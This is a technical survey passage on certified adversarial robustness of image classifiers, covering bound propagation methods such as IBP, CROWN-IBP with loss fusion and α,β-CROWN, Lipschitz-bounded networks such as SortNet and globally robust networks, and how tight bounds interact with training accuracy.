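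Training the largest CIFAR-10 network on four GPUs took about 25 hours with CROWN-IBP and 11 with IBP. Across the networks timed, CROWN-IBP took roughly 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP. The theoretical limit with ten classes is nine times as long, one for each rival class, but the measured ratio is lower because the backward pass runs only during the ramp-up and makes better use of the GPU. Methods that use linear relaxation at every layer are much slower. One MNIST network took 17 minutes to train with IBP, an hour with CROWN-IBP and 45 hours with the method of Wong and colleagues.

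### The cost of many classes

Each rival needs its own row, because both w_t − w_j and the choice between lower and upper lines at every ReLU depend on the rival. Ten classes need nine rows, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes need 999. The merged last layer in plain IBP also has one row per rival, but those rows pass through only one layer. In CROWN-IBP they pass through the whole network, and training has to store the intermediate results for all of them.

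Xu and colleagues remove this cost during training with a technique they call loss fusion. Training doesn't need a bound for each rival. It needs only an upper bound on the loss, which is a single number. Write d_j = y_j − y_t for the lead of rival j over the correct class. Cross-entropy is then

ln S, where S = Σ exp(d_j),

and the sum runs over all the classes, including t itself, which contributes exp(0) = 1. Since the logarithm is increasing, an upper bound on S gives an upper bound on the loss.

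The exponential curves upwards, so between any two points it lies below the straight line that joins them. Box propagation with the merged last layer gives a lower and an upper limit for each d_j, and the line between those limits bounds exp(d_j) from above. If its slope is s_j, the sum of the lines is a constant plus Σ s_j d_j. Each d_j is linear in the last hidden vector h, so we can add the rows together before the backward pass begins:

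Σ s_j (w_j − w_t).

The program computes limits and slopes for every class in the last layer. It then passes a single combined row back through the network, however many classes there are, so the amount of computation is of the same order as for an ordinary prediction.

In the earlier three-class example, h_1 lies between 1 and 3 and h_2 between 0 and 1. Class 1 is correct, and the two rivals' leads are

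d_2 = −0.5h_1 − h_2 − 1, between −3.5 and −1.5

d_3 = −h_1 + 1.5h_2 − 1, between −4 and −0.5.

The lines are 0.096d_2 + 0.368 and 0.168d_3 + 0.691. Adding them, and 1 for the correct class, gives

S ≤ 1.794 − 0.216h_1 + 0.156h_2.

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1.73 at (1, 1), so the loss is at most ln 1.73 = 0.55. Inserting each rival's worst case separately gives a looser bound of ln(1 + e^−1.5 + e^−0.5) = 0.60. The true maximum loss is 0.52. The fused bound is tighter than the separate one because it accounts for the rivals' worst cases occurring at different points, (1, 0) and (1, 1).

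Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is never looser when both methods start from the same limits on the d_j. (They call it a lower bound on S in the main text, but correctly use an upper bound in the appendix proof.) As they note, this guarantee doesn't apply to a comparison with CROWN-IBP in practice, because fusion takes its limits on the d_j from boxes, while CROWN-IBP computes tighter ones with its backward pass.

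Fusion is of little use for certifying robustness. If the upper bound on S is below 2, the rivals' terms add up to less than 1, so every d_j is negative and the input is robust. But with 200 classes, a correct class that leads every rival by 5 can still have S = 1 + 199e^−5 = 2.34, so the fused bound would fail to certify the input despite this large lead.

### Results with 200 and 1,000 classes

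Fusion made training with backward bounds possible on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) and on ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels (1,000 classes). The table shows seconds per epoch on four GPUs, with the largest batch that fits in memory.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | IBP | Backward bound, no fusion | Backward bound, fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 46.5 | 28.2 |
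| Seven-layer network, Tiny ImageNet | 22.2 | 56.5 | 4,344 | 98.0 |
| ResNeXt, Tiny ImageNet | 21.5 | 59.4 | 5,581 | 119.3 |
| WideResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 98.0 | 370.7 | Out of memory | 604.7 |

For the seven-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, fusion is 44 times faster. Part of the speedup is due to memory, which limited batches to 12 images without fusion and 600 with it. The ramp-up on this dataset lasts 400 epochs, so it would take 20 days without fusion and takes 11 hours with it.

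The gains in certified accuracy are modest. On Tiny ImageNet at ε = 1/255, Xu and colleagues trained four architectures, and verified error was between 0.65 and 1.43 points lower than with IBP. For the best network, a WideResNet, it fell from 85.15% to 84.14%. On the reduced ImageNet at the same radius, another WideResNet had a verified error of 91.27%, compared with 93.87% for the IBP network of Gowal and colleagues. The two ImageNet networks have different architectures, so the bound may not account for the whole difference. As with CROWN-IBP, the last epochs of training and the final evaluation use boxes alone.

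### Which bounds verifiers use today

Verifiers that run after training can take far more time per image, and the leading ones rely on linear relaxation. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) conclude that the best tools are converging on linear bounds computed on graphics processors, combined with branch and bound. The tools in third and fourth place, PyRAT and CORA, use zonotopes instead. α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2. α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021, according to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) and the results of the 2026 competition.

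α,β-CROWN builds on the backward pass described above. Instead of fixing each slope α by a rule, it adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound, and it improves the limits on the hidden units in the same way. If the bound is still not positive, it turns to branch and bound. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the version that splits the input box: the lines fit more closely on smaller boxes, and the program can process tens of thousands of them at once. For networks with many inputs, the verifier usually splits on uncertain ReLUs instead, and the β in its name refers to the variables that bring these added constraints into the backward pass. Ladner and colleagues list cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations, as a further way in which the 2026 version tightens its bounds.

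Having many classes is less of a problem here, because the verifier handles each image once and stores nothing for training. The 2025 competition included residual networks with 100 classes for CIFAR-100 and 200 for Tiny ImageNet, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. The organisers of these benchmarks had removed the images that plain CROWN could certify.

### Whether tighter bounds make output design unnecessary

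For a single audit of a small network, a developer generally has little reason to change how the classifier produces or compares its scores. The developer can run α,β-CROWN on the existing network, since it already follows a perturbation through every layer and bounds the score differences.

The argument is weaker when certificates must be computed quickly. At the speeds measured in 2021, certifying 10,000 images one at a time takes about a minute with IBP, two minutes with CROWN-IBP and 42 minutes with CROWN. A verifier that used its full 100 seconds on each image would need more than 11 days. A deployed system that checks every input may not be able to wait even the quarter of a second that CROWN takes per image, and training needs new bounds for every example at every epoch. Even CROWN-IBP becomes impractical at 200 classes unless the developer fuses the loss, and loss fusion doesn't supply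 the certificates.

A tighter bound also cannot certify robustness that the network lacks. No verifier could raise the certified accuracy of the IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 above 50%, and exceeding that limit requires a different network.

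## Classifiers with other decision rules or Lipschitz-bounded scores

A designer can change the network itself in two ways so that comparing separately bounded scores understates robustness less. One is to change the rule that turns outputs into a class, so that each condition in the rule involves a single output. The other is to limit how fast the scores can change with the input, so that the gap between the top two scores is itself a certificate of robustness.

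### Rules that use one output at a time

With two classes, a network needs only one output, z. It predicts class 1 if z is positive and class 2 otherwise. Any network with two scores can take this form by setting z = y_1 − y_2, which has the weight row w_1 − w_2. Applying the box formulas to z is the same as applying the difference test. The decisions and the cross-entropy loss stay the same, so accuracy does not change.

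With more classes, we can choose one as a reference and subtract its score from all the others, as statisticians often do in logistic regression. The reference class then has a score of 0, so it wins when every other output is negative, and another class beats it when that class's output is positive. Each comparison with the reference involves only one output, so bounding the outputs separately loses no precision. But comparing two non-reference classes still involves two outputs.

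The three-class example shows the effect. The scores for classes 1, 2 and 3 are 2h_1 + 0.5h_2 + 1, 1.5h_1 − 0.5h_2 and h_1 + 2h_2, with h_1 between 1 and 3 and h_2 between 0 and 1. Class 1 is correct, and the table gives the bound on its lead over each rival that comes from bounding each score separately.

| Reference class | Lead over class 2 | Lead over class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | −2 |
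| Class 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Class 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Class 3 | −1 | 0.5 |

The reference here must be the correct class, so no fixed choice works for every input. With ten classes, only 9 of the 45 pairs include the reference.

### Accepting a class by the signs of the outputs

Suppose the classifier assigns class t only if output t is positive and all the others are negative, and rejects the input if no class qualifies. The outputs that lead to class t then form an unbounded box. As with the score differences, each condition involves a single coordinate, so the tightest box around the outputs proves robustness whenever the classifier is robust. The proof can fail for a robust classifier only if the bounds computed through the hidden layers are loose.

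This exactness doesn't produce more certificates for a given network. Certification under the sign rule requires l_t > 0 > u_j for every rival, while the separate-score test requires only l_t > u_j. Any input certified under the sign rule would therefore also pass the separate-score test if the network chose the highest score. The gap between the test and true robustness closes because the sign rule has a stricter condition for assigning a class. With scores of 5, 3 and −1, for example, the highest-score rule picks the first class, but the sign rule rejects the input.

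A network trained for the sign rule might still be useful. Its last layer has the same weight rows for every example, so training avoids the label-dependent matrices that use so much memory when there are 1,000 classes. Certification is also easier if rejecting an altered input does no harm. A positive lower bound on output t then guarantees that no allowed input is accepted as another class, since every other class requires output t to be negative.

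Error-correcting codes let a classifier tolerate some wrong signs. Each class gets a pattern of signs over a longer list of outputs, and the classifier picks the class whose pattern has the fewest mismatches. If every pair of patterns differs in at least d places, the classifier tolerates up to (d − 1)/2 wrong signs. A standard code with 15 outputs has 32 patterns with d = 7, so it tolerates three. Under the plain sign rule, the patterns for two classes differ in only two places, so it tolerates none. For the 15-output code, a box test can count the outputs whose limits don't guarantee the right sign and certify the input if there are at most three. But this count can overstate how many signs are wrong at once, because four signs may each flip at some allowed input without all flipping at the same one.

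The loss in accuracy depends on how many inputs a trained network rejects. The discussion of globally robust networks below includes one measurement for a related rule.

Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, use boxes in the input space instead. Their classifier, Box-NN, assigns each class a union of boxes, and its certificates cover attackers who change a few pixels by any amount. Box-NN improved on earlier certificates of this kind for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but these certificates are measured in altered pixels, which can't be compared with ε.

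### When the margin needs a factor of two

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. L depends on the norm we use to measure these changes. The infinity norm is the largest absolute change in any coordinate, which we have used for ε so far. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose that each score has constant L in the infinity norm. A perturbation of size ε moves each score by at most Lε, so the scores lie in a box of radius Lε around their current values. The separate-score test then requires

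y_t(x) − y_j(x) > 2Lε for every rival j.

The left-hand side is the margin over rival class j. Once L is known, checking this certificate requires only an ordinary prediction, so it takes less computation than box propagation.

We can replace 2L with a Lipschitz constant for the score difference y_t − y_j. Suppose the last layer is linear and no hidden unit changes by more than the largest change in the input. Then the difference has constant Σ |w_ti − w_ji|, and the test becomes the difference test with every radius r_i equal to ε. In the two-class example, the scores have constants 2.5 and 2, and their difference has constant 1.5. The margin at the centre of the hidden box is 2.5, so using L = 2.5 for both scores certifies a radius of 0.5, while using the constant for the difference certifies 1.67.

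The factor that multiplies L depends on the norm. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, gives the certified radius as the smallest margin divided by L times 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1 for the p-norm. The factor 2^(1/q) is 2 for the infinity norm and √2 for the Euclidean norm. In the Euclidean case, L limits the length of the change in the whole score vector, so two scores can't both change by the full Lε. Their difference changes most, by √2Lε, when each moves by Lε/√2 in opposite directions.

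The full factor of two is necessary when one perturbation can lower the correct score and raise the rival at the maximum rate. Take a single input x, with an example of class 1 at x = 0 and one of class 2 at x = 1, and let

y_1 = −|x| and y_2 = −|x − 1|.

Both scores have Lipschitz constant 1. At x = 0 the margin is 1, so the certified radius is 1/2, and the scores do tie at x = 1/2.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, prove a version with many inputs, each 0 or 1, so any two different examples are 1 apart in the infinity norm. For every labelling into two classes, there are scores with Lipschitz constant 1 that give each example a margin of 1 and so a certified radius of 1/2. No classifier can give two examples with different labels a larger radius each, because the midpoint between them is 1/2 away from both.

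At x = −4 in the one-input example, the scores are −4 and −5. The margin is again 1 and the certificate again covers a radius of 1/2, but the true radius is 4.5. Between −4 and 0 the two scores rise together, so the margin stays the same. The factor of two needlessly shrinks the certified radius here because it allows for the scores moving in opposite directions, which they don't do near this input.

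Using one output doesn't automatically remove the factor. In this example, half the difference, (y_1 − y_2)/2, has Lipschitz constant 1, but its value is half the margin, so the certified radius is unchanged. The radius increases only if the difference has a smaller Lipschitz constant.

### Distance networks and SortNet, in the infinity norm

In an ordinary linear layer, a box of radius ε can grow with the sum of the absolute weights. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, avoid this growth by replacing the linear layers with units that compute

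u = max over i of |x_i − w_i|, plus a bias b.

Each neuron in a distance network outputs u = max_i |x_i − w_i|, the distance between its input x and its weight vector w in the infinity norm. If no x_i changes by more than ε, then u changes by at most ε. Every layer therefore has Lipschitz constant 1 in this norm, and so does the whole network. Each class's score is the negative of its final distance, so an input is certified against changes of up to ε if its top score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε. Distance networks can still approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded region as closely as desired.

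Training them is difficult because the gradient of a maximum is usually nonzero in only one coordinate. With ordinary gradient descent, fewer than 1% of the parameters changed in an epoch. Zhang, Cai and colleagues therefore start with a p-norm at p = 8, which gives every coordinate some influence, then raise p to 1,000 and finish with the infinity norm. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this smoothing raised certified accuracy from 7.02% to 32.56%, and changes to initialization and weight decay raised it to 33.30%.

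The last layer of a distance network isn't linear, so it has no row w_t − w_j to use in the difference test. A second design adds a small ordinary network with one hidden layer on top of the distance layers. The distance layers supply a box of radius ε around the small network's inputs, and IBP propagates that box through it. Its last layer is linear, so the difference test applies. This design certified 35.42%, but its clean accuracy was 50.80%, compared with 56.80% for the pure distance network. The two designs differ in more than the final test, so their results don't isolate the test's effect.

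Zhang, Jiang and colleagues explain why earlier Lipschitz networks did so badly in the infinity norm. Suppose a unit has to detect whether any of d inputs equals 1 when the rest are 0. If the unit is linear with Lipschitz constant 1, its absolute weights add up to at most 1, so at least one input has a weight of size 1/d or less. Turning on that input alone changes the output by at most 1/d, whereas a maximum rises from 0 to 1 whichever input we turn on. They prove that, on some datasets of this kind, no network of such linear layers and coordinate-wise activations can certify a radius above 1/(2d), although a radius of 1/2 is possible. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, 1/(2d) is about 0.0006.

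Each SortNet unit adds a bias to each input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and forms a weighted sum, so it can use more than the maximum. The absolute weights sum to at most 1, which keeps the unit's Lipschitz constant at most 1. In the practical version, the k-th largest value has weight (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), where 0 ≤ ρ < 1. Setting ρ = 0 gives the distance unit.

This choice of weights allows training without sorting. The program drops each value at random with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the rest. The k-th largest value is the maximum when the program keeps it and drops the k − 1 larger ones, which happens with probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1). The average result therefore equals the weighted sum.

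The table shows the CIFAR-10 results that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected, with training times on one graphics processor. The improved distance network uses a training method from 2022, and the improved IBP uses a shorter schedule from 2021.

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 19.0 | 61.46% | 44.79% | 50.99% | 29.19% |
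| IBP, improved training | 70.4 | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| CROWN-IBP | 87.2 | 71.52% | 53.97% | 45.98% | 33.06% |
| Distance network | 19.7 | 60.33% | 50.94% | 56.80% | 33.30% |
| Distance network, improved training | 18.9 | 60.61% | 54.12% | 54.30% | 40.06% |
| SortNet | 14.0 | 65.96% | 56.67% | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| SortNet with ordinary network on top | 13.4 | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.13% | 39.99% |

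At 8/255, SortNet had higher clean and certified accuracy than the IBP and CROWN-IBP networks. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP had higher clean accuracy than SortNet. COLT, which certifies with mixed-integer programming, outperformed SortNet on both measures at this radius, with 78.4% clean and 60.5% certified accuracy. However, COLT took about 100,000 seconds to certify the test set, compared with 8 seconds for SortNet.

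The better training method of 2022 raised the certified accuracy of distance networks at 8/255 by nearly seven percentage points, far more than switching to SortNet then added.

The advantage was smaller on datasets with more classes. On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, at ε = 1/255, the larger SortNet with an ordinary network on top certified 9.54% of images, compared with 8.73% for CROWN-IBP with loss fusion. Its clean accuracy was lower (14.79% against 16.23%). The smaller version certified 9.02% and took 715 seconds per epoch, while CROWN-IBP took 16,269 seconds.

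### Balls combined with boxes, in the Euclidean norm

If the attacker's limit is a Euclidean distance, the allowed inputs form a ball, which a box fits poorly in many dimensions. IBP has to certify the smallest box around the ball, including its corners. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, those corners are √3,072, or about 55, times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

Lee, Lee and Park, in *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound*, introduced Box Constraint Propagation in 2020 to use both shapes. The method carries a ball through the network by multiplying its radius at each linear layer by the layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. ReLUs don't enlarge the ball. The method also carries a box. At each linear layer, it computes one new box from the old box and another around the image of the ball, and keeps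 their intersection. (The printed formula takes the larger of the two upper limits and the smaller of the two lower limits, which gives a box around both. An intersection needs the reverse.)

At the last hidden layer, the method bounds the score difference directly by minimising (w_t − w_j)·h over the vectors h that lie in both the ball and the box. The algorithm starts at the point in the ball where this difference is smallest and moves any coordinate outside the box to the box's edge. It then stretches the remaining coordinates until the point is back on the ball's surface, and repeats both steps if necessary.

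In the two-class example, suppose we also know that h is within Euclidean distance 1 of (2, 0.5), the centre of its box. The lead of class 1 is 0.5h_1 + h_2 + 1.

| Constraint on h | Lowest lead |
|---|---|
| Ball only | 1.38 |
| Box only | 1.50 |
| Ball and box | 1.57 |

The lowest point of the ball has h_2 = −0.39, which the box excludes. Moving h_2 to 0 and lowering h_1 to 1.13 gives the combined minimum.

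Lee and colleagues measured how far the bound raises the rivals' scores relative to the correct one. Adding the boxes reduced this increase by an average of 55.4% on MNIST, 45.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.3% on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, their method, Box Constraint Propagation, certified 51.30% of images. An older method that uses only Lipschitz constants certified 38.11%, and IBP certified 23.42%. In the infinity norm, Box Constraint Propagation performs about as well as IBP.

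### Globally robust networks, in the Euclidean norm

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, showed that Lipschitz constants alone can do better with a different training method. They build the certificate into the classifier as an extra class that means "reject". If class t has the highest score and each score y_k has constant K_k, the reject score is

the maximum over rivals j of y_j + (K_t + K_j)ε.

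The network predicts t only if y_t exceeds this score, which is the separate-score test. Replacing K_t + K_j with a constant K_tj for the difference y_t − y_j gives the tighter difference test. One can compute K_tj by multiplying the length of w_t − w_j by the spectral norms of the earlier layers. For random weight rows with many entries, the length of w_t − w_j is about √2 times the length of one row, while the separate lengths of w_t and w_j add up to about twice the length of one row. Using K_tj therefore gives a radius about 41% larger before training, the same gain as for boxes.

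An answer other than "reject" is robust at radius ε. If two inputs are at most 2ε apart and the network rejects neither, it must give them the same class. Their midpoint is within ε of both, so both answers must match the original classifier's prediction there.

Leino and colleagues train on all the classes, including the reject class, which is never the correct label. The network therefore reduces its loss by making correct predictions with enough margin to avoid rejection. They also found that MinMax activations, which sort pairs of values, worked better than ReLUs.

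The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255.

| Method | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Seconds per epoch | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 60.1% | 56.2% | 50.9% | 516.8 | 60 |
| Box Constraint Propagation | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 47.5 | 200 |
| Globally robust network | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% | 6.9 | 800 |

Training took about 1.5 hours for the globally robust network, 2.6 hours for Box Constraint Propagation and 8.6 hours for the method of Wong and colleagues, which ran on a different graphics processor. Certifying the whole test set took 0.4, 5.8 and 2,516 seconds, in the same order. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each image and takes a vote, certified 64.2%. However, its guarantee is only probabilistic, and certifying the test set took more than ten hours.

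The table also shows that adding the reject class lowers accuracy on the unaltered images from 77.0% to 58.4%. The 18.6-point difference comes from images that the scores alone classify correctly but the network rejects because it cannot certify the answers.

Box Constraint Propagation uses more information about each input, yet it certified fewer images. Part of the difference comes from the activation function, but even with ReLUs, globally robust networks matched or beat the other two methods, so a tighter bound during training was not essential.

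A local Lipschitz constant applies only near one input and can be much smaller than the global one. But Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants certify a finite set of examples, another classifier exists for which a single global constant certifies the same examples. Its score is the distance to the nearest boundary between differently labelled examples, so the score changes at the same rate everywhere. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a classifier.

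The trained CIFAR-10 network fell short of this ideal. Its global constant was between 11.0 and 15.8, while a search found local constants averaging only 3.7. Leino and colleagues estimate that using 11.0 instead of 15.8 would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%, so better estimates of the global constant could still help.

### Recent results in each norm

Certified accuracies at the same ε are not comparable across norms. On CIFAR-10, an infinity-norm box of radius 2/255 extends to a Euclidean distance of 111/255 from its center. A Euclidean certificate of radius 36/255 covers an infinity-norm box of radius only 0.65/255.

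*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports results in both norms. Its network, BRONet-L, has a clean accuracy of 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and certifies 70.6% of images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, about 12 points more than the globally robust network of 2021. At a Euclidean radius of 108/255, it certifies 42.5%. The Euclidean ball of radius 108/255 contains the infinity-norm box of radius 1.95/255, so the network also certifies at least 42.5% of images for that box.

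STAPS, which trains with box bounds, certifies 62.7% of images at radius 2/255 in the infinity norm. But under infinity-norm attacks at this radius, BRONet-L classifies 68.8% of images correctly, compared with 65.9% for STAPS. BRONet-L may therefore be about as robust as the STAPS network, with a certificate too loose in this norm to show it.

At 8/255 in the infinity norm, the best box-trained networks in the same comparison certify 35.3%, still below SortNet's 40.39% from 2022. At 2/255 the order reverses, with STAPS well ahead of SortNet's 56.94%.

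For the Euclidean norm, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained networks with one to two billion parameters, while most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million. Each training update keeps the weight matrices orthogonal, so they preserve lengths exactly. Instead of using convolutions, the networks shift some of the features to neighbouring positions, which also preserves lengths. On ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 1, these networks improved certified accuracy by up to 8 points over earlier Lipschitz networks, and the gains continued as the networks grew.

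These designs do not yet extend to transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. A standard attention layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on the input, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Researchers have built attention layers with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

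## Training for tight boxes and its cost in accuracy

The difference test leaves the boxes around the hidden layers as loose as before. A better verifier can work around this looseness, and training can reduce it. Boxes certified almost as many images as an exact solver did on Gowal and colleagues' IBP-trained digit classifiers. But such training also lowers clean accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, the IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 scored about 21 points below the PGD-trained one.

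### Measuring tightness

Mao and colleagues measure the looseness with a ratio they call propagation tightness. For each output of a network, it is

(radius of the smallest box around the reachable outputs) / (radius of the box from IBP).

At a tightness of 1, IBP is exact. At 0.01, its box is 100 times too wide.

Both radii have simple formulas in a deep linear network, which is a stack of linear layers with no activation functions. With two layers, the network computes W_2 W_1 x. This is a single linear function, so applying the box formula to the product gives the exact radius, |W_2 W_1| ε. IBP applies the formula to each layer in turn and gets |W_2| |W_1| ε. For input j and output i, these come to

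|Σ W_2,ik W_1,kj| ε and Σ |W_2,ik W_1,kj| ε,

where the sums run over the hidden units k. Each product is the weight of one path from the input through a hidden unit to the output. In the exact radius, positive and negative paths can cancel, while IBP adds up their sizes.

For example, let h_1 = x_1 + x_2, h_2 = x_1 − x_2 and y = h_1 + h_2. The two paths from x_2 cancel, so y = 2x_1. If each input can change by up to 0.1, y can change by up to 0.2. IBP doesn't account for the cancellation. It gives each hidden unit a radius of 0.2 and y a radius of 0.4, so the tightness is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Bounding two scores separately before subtracting them causes the same kind of error, because the subtraction acts as one more linear layer.

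The exact box is hard to compute for a ReLU network, so Mao and colleagues use a local version, for an input box so small that no ReLU switches on or off. The network is linear over such a box, so the formulas apply once we delete the units that are off. On a small MNIST network, the local value was within about 0.5% of the true value for ε up to 0.05, and within 2.2% at ε = 0.1.

### Why large networks start out loose

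Suppose the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation 1. The average size of one weight is √(2/π), so a path product has an average size of 2/π. With n hidden units, the sizes add up to about 2n/π. The signed sum behaves like a random walk, and its average size is only about √(2n/π). Dividing gives

tightness ≈ √(π/(2n)) ≈ 1.25/√n.

With 500 hidden units, the tightness is 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide. ReLUs help a little because about half of them are off at initialization, which halves the number of paths and raises tightness by a factor of √2.

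Depth makes the problem much worse, because the errors of successive layers multiply. Mao and colleagues prove that the tightness of a linear network with L layers is at most the two-layer value raised to the power L/2, rounded down. For six layers with at least 500 units in each hidden layer, this limit is 0.056³, or about 0.0002, so the box is more than 5,000 times too wide. (The theorems compare average radii.)

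Starting with smaller weights does not make the boxes tighter, because it shrinks both radii in the same proportion. In 2021, Shi and colleagues introduced an initialization that keeps boxes from growing with depth. Most IBP training now uses it, but it also leaves tightness unchanged.

### Sign conditions for exact boxes

Tightness reaches 1 only if no paths cancel. In a two-layer linear network, all nonzero paths from a given input to a given output must therefore have the same sign. Non-negative weights satisfy this condition, as do some other patterns of weights.

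If every weight is nonzero, the condition is very restrictive. For any two inputs and two outputs, four paths run through each hidden unit, and each of the four weights involved appears in two of them. The product of the four path weights is therefore a square, and so positive. Without cancellation, each entry of W_2 W_1 has the same sign as its paths, so the product of the four corresponding entries is also positive, and the signs of any three determine the sign of the fourth.

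For a network with d inputs and d outputs, the signs in one row and one column then determine the rest, so we can choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs, or 19 of 100 when d = 10. No such network can output both x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2, which would need three plus signs and one minus. In a classifier, the classes fall into at most two groups, and raising any input moves all the scores in one group in one direction and all those in the other group in the opposite direction.

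Zero weights relax this restriction. If each hidden unit copies one input, the next layer can have any signs and the boxes are still exact, but this takes as many hidden units as inputs. Mao and colleagues also study a layer too narrow to copy every input. It compresses a large number of inputs to k random directions and then expands them again. The IBP radius grows by a factor of about 2k/π, and the exact radius by only about √(2k/π).

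### What IBP training changes

For deep linear networks, Mao and colleagues prove that IBP training tends to raise tightness. Under their conditions, a small gradient step never lowers tightness if it reduces the extra loss from the perturbation (the loss on the IBP box minus the loss on the unaltered input). The main condition is that changing the weights has a much smaller proportional effect on the exact radii than on the IBP radii. The proof adds the radius of the correct score to that of each rival, so it covers training on separate score limits but does not directly cover the merged bound.

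Experiments show the same effect in ReLU networks. With IBP training on CIFAR-10, a small network's tightness increased with the training radius, reaching 0.98, while PGD training barely changed it. The table compares training methods on a four-layer network. COLT uses no IBP bounds, IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty, and SABR propagates boxes smaller than the full perturbation.

| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
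|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | Not given | 0.007 | 69.3% | Not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Clean accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii, but how certified accuracy varies with tightness depends on the radius. At 2/255, the network with the highest certified accuracy has a tightness of only 0.033, so its boxes are about 30 times too wide, and its certificates come from a complete verifier. At 8/255, the networks with nearly exact boxes have the highest certified accuracy. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers, so gaps of about a percentage point may reflect different set-ups.

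Width and depth also have different effects after training. Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers and found that the share of training images IBP certified peaked at seven layers. Widening the seven-layer network, from half to 16 times its usual width, kept raising the share, though by less each time.

The gains on test images were small. Doubling the width raised certified accuracy at 2/255 from 55.85% to 56.18% with IBP, and from 62.84% to 63.28% with SABR. With IBP at 8/255, certified accuracy fell from 34.17% to 33.98%, although Mao and colleagues write that greater width improved it in every setting. The effect was much larger in a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers. Going from 100 to 400 units per layer raised certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 from 67.71% to 79.89%, even though tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803.

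### Why tighter bounds often train worse networks

Training on a tighter bound often lowers a network's accuracy, which is surprising if loose boxes force the network to give up accuracy. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network at ε = 0.3 with five different bounds, and certified each trained network with the bound used to train it. They also scored each bound's precision on an ordinarily trained network by adding up the share of images the bound certified over a range of radii.

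| Bound | Precision | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% |

DeepZ encloses each uncertain ReLU between two parallel lines. The hBox bound tracks linear functions up to an uncertain ReLU, which it encloses in a box. CROWN-IBP here refers to using the backward bound throughout training, without the usual switch to boxes near the end.

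If one bound is always tighter than another, it certifies every network that the looser bound certifies, so the best network it can certify is at least as good. The poor results must therefore occur because gradient descent doesn't find that network. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the training loss.

One problem is that a bound can jump when a weight changes slightly. Take an input x between −1 and 1, a hidden unit h = ReLU(x + w) and a score h + 1, where w is the only weight. For any w from −1 to 1, the lowest score is exactly 1, and box propagation finds it. CROWN chooses the slope of its lower line by comparing the two ends of the ReLU's input range. The slope is 0 for w up to 0, which gives a bound of 1, and 1 for w above 0, which gives a bound of w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes 0. Its gradient is zero just before that point, so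 gradient descent cannot detect the drop in advance.

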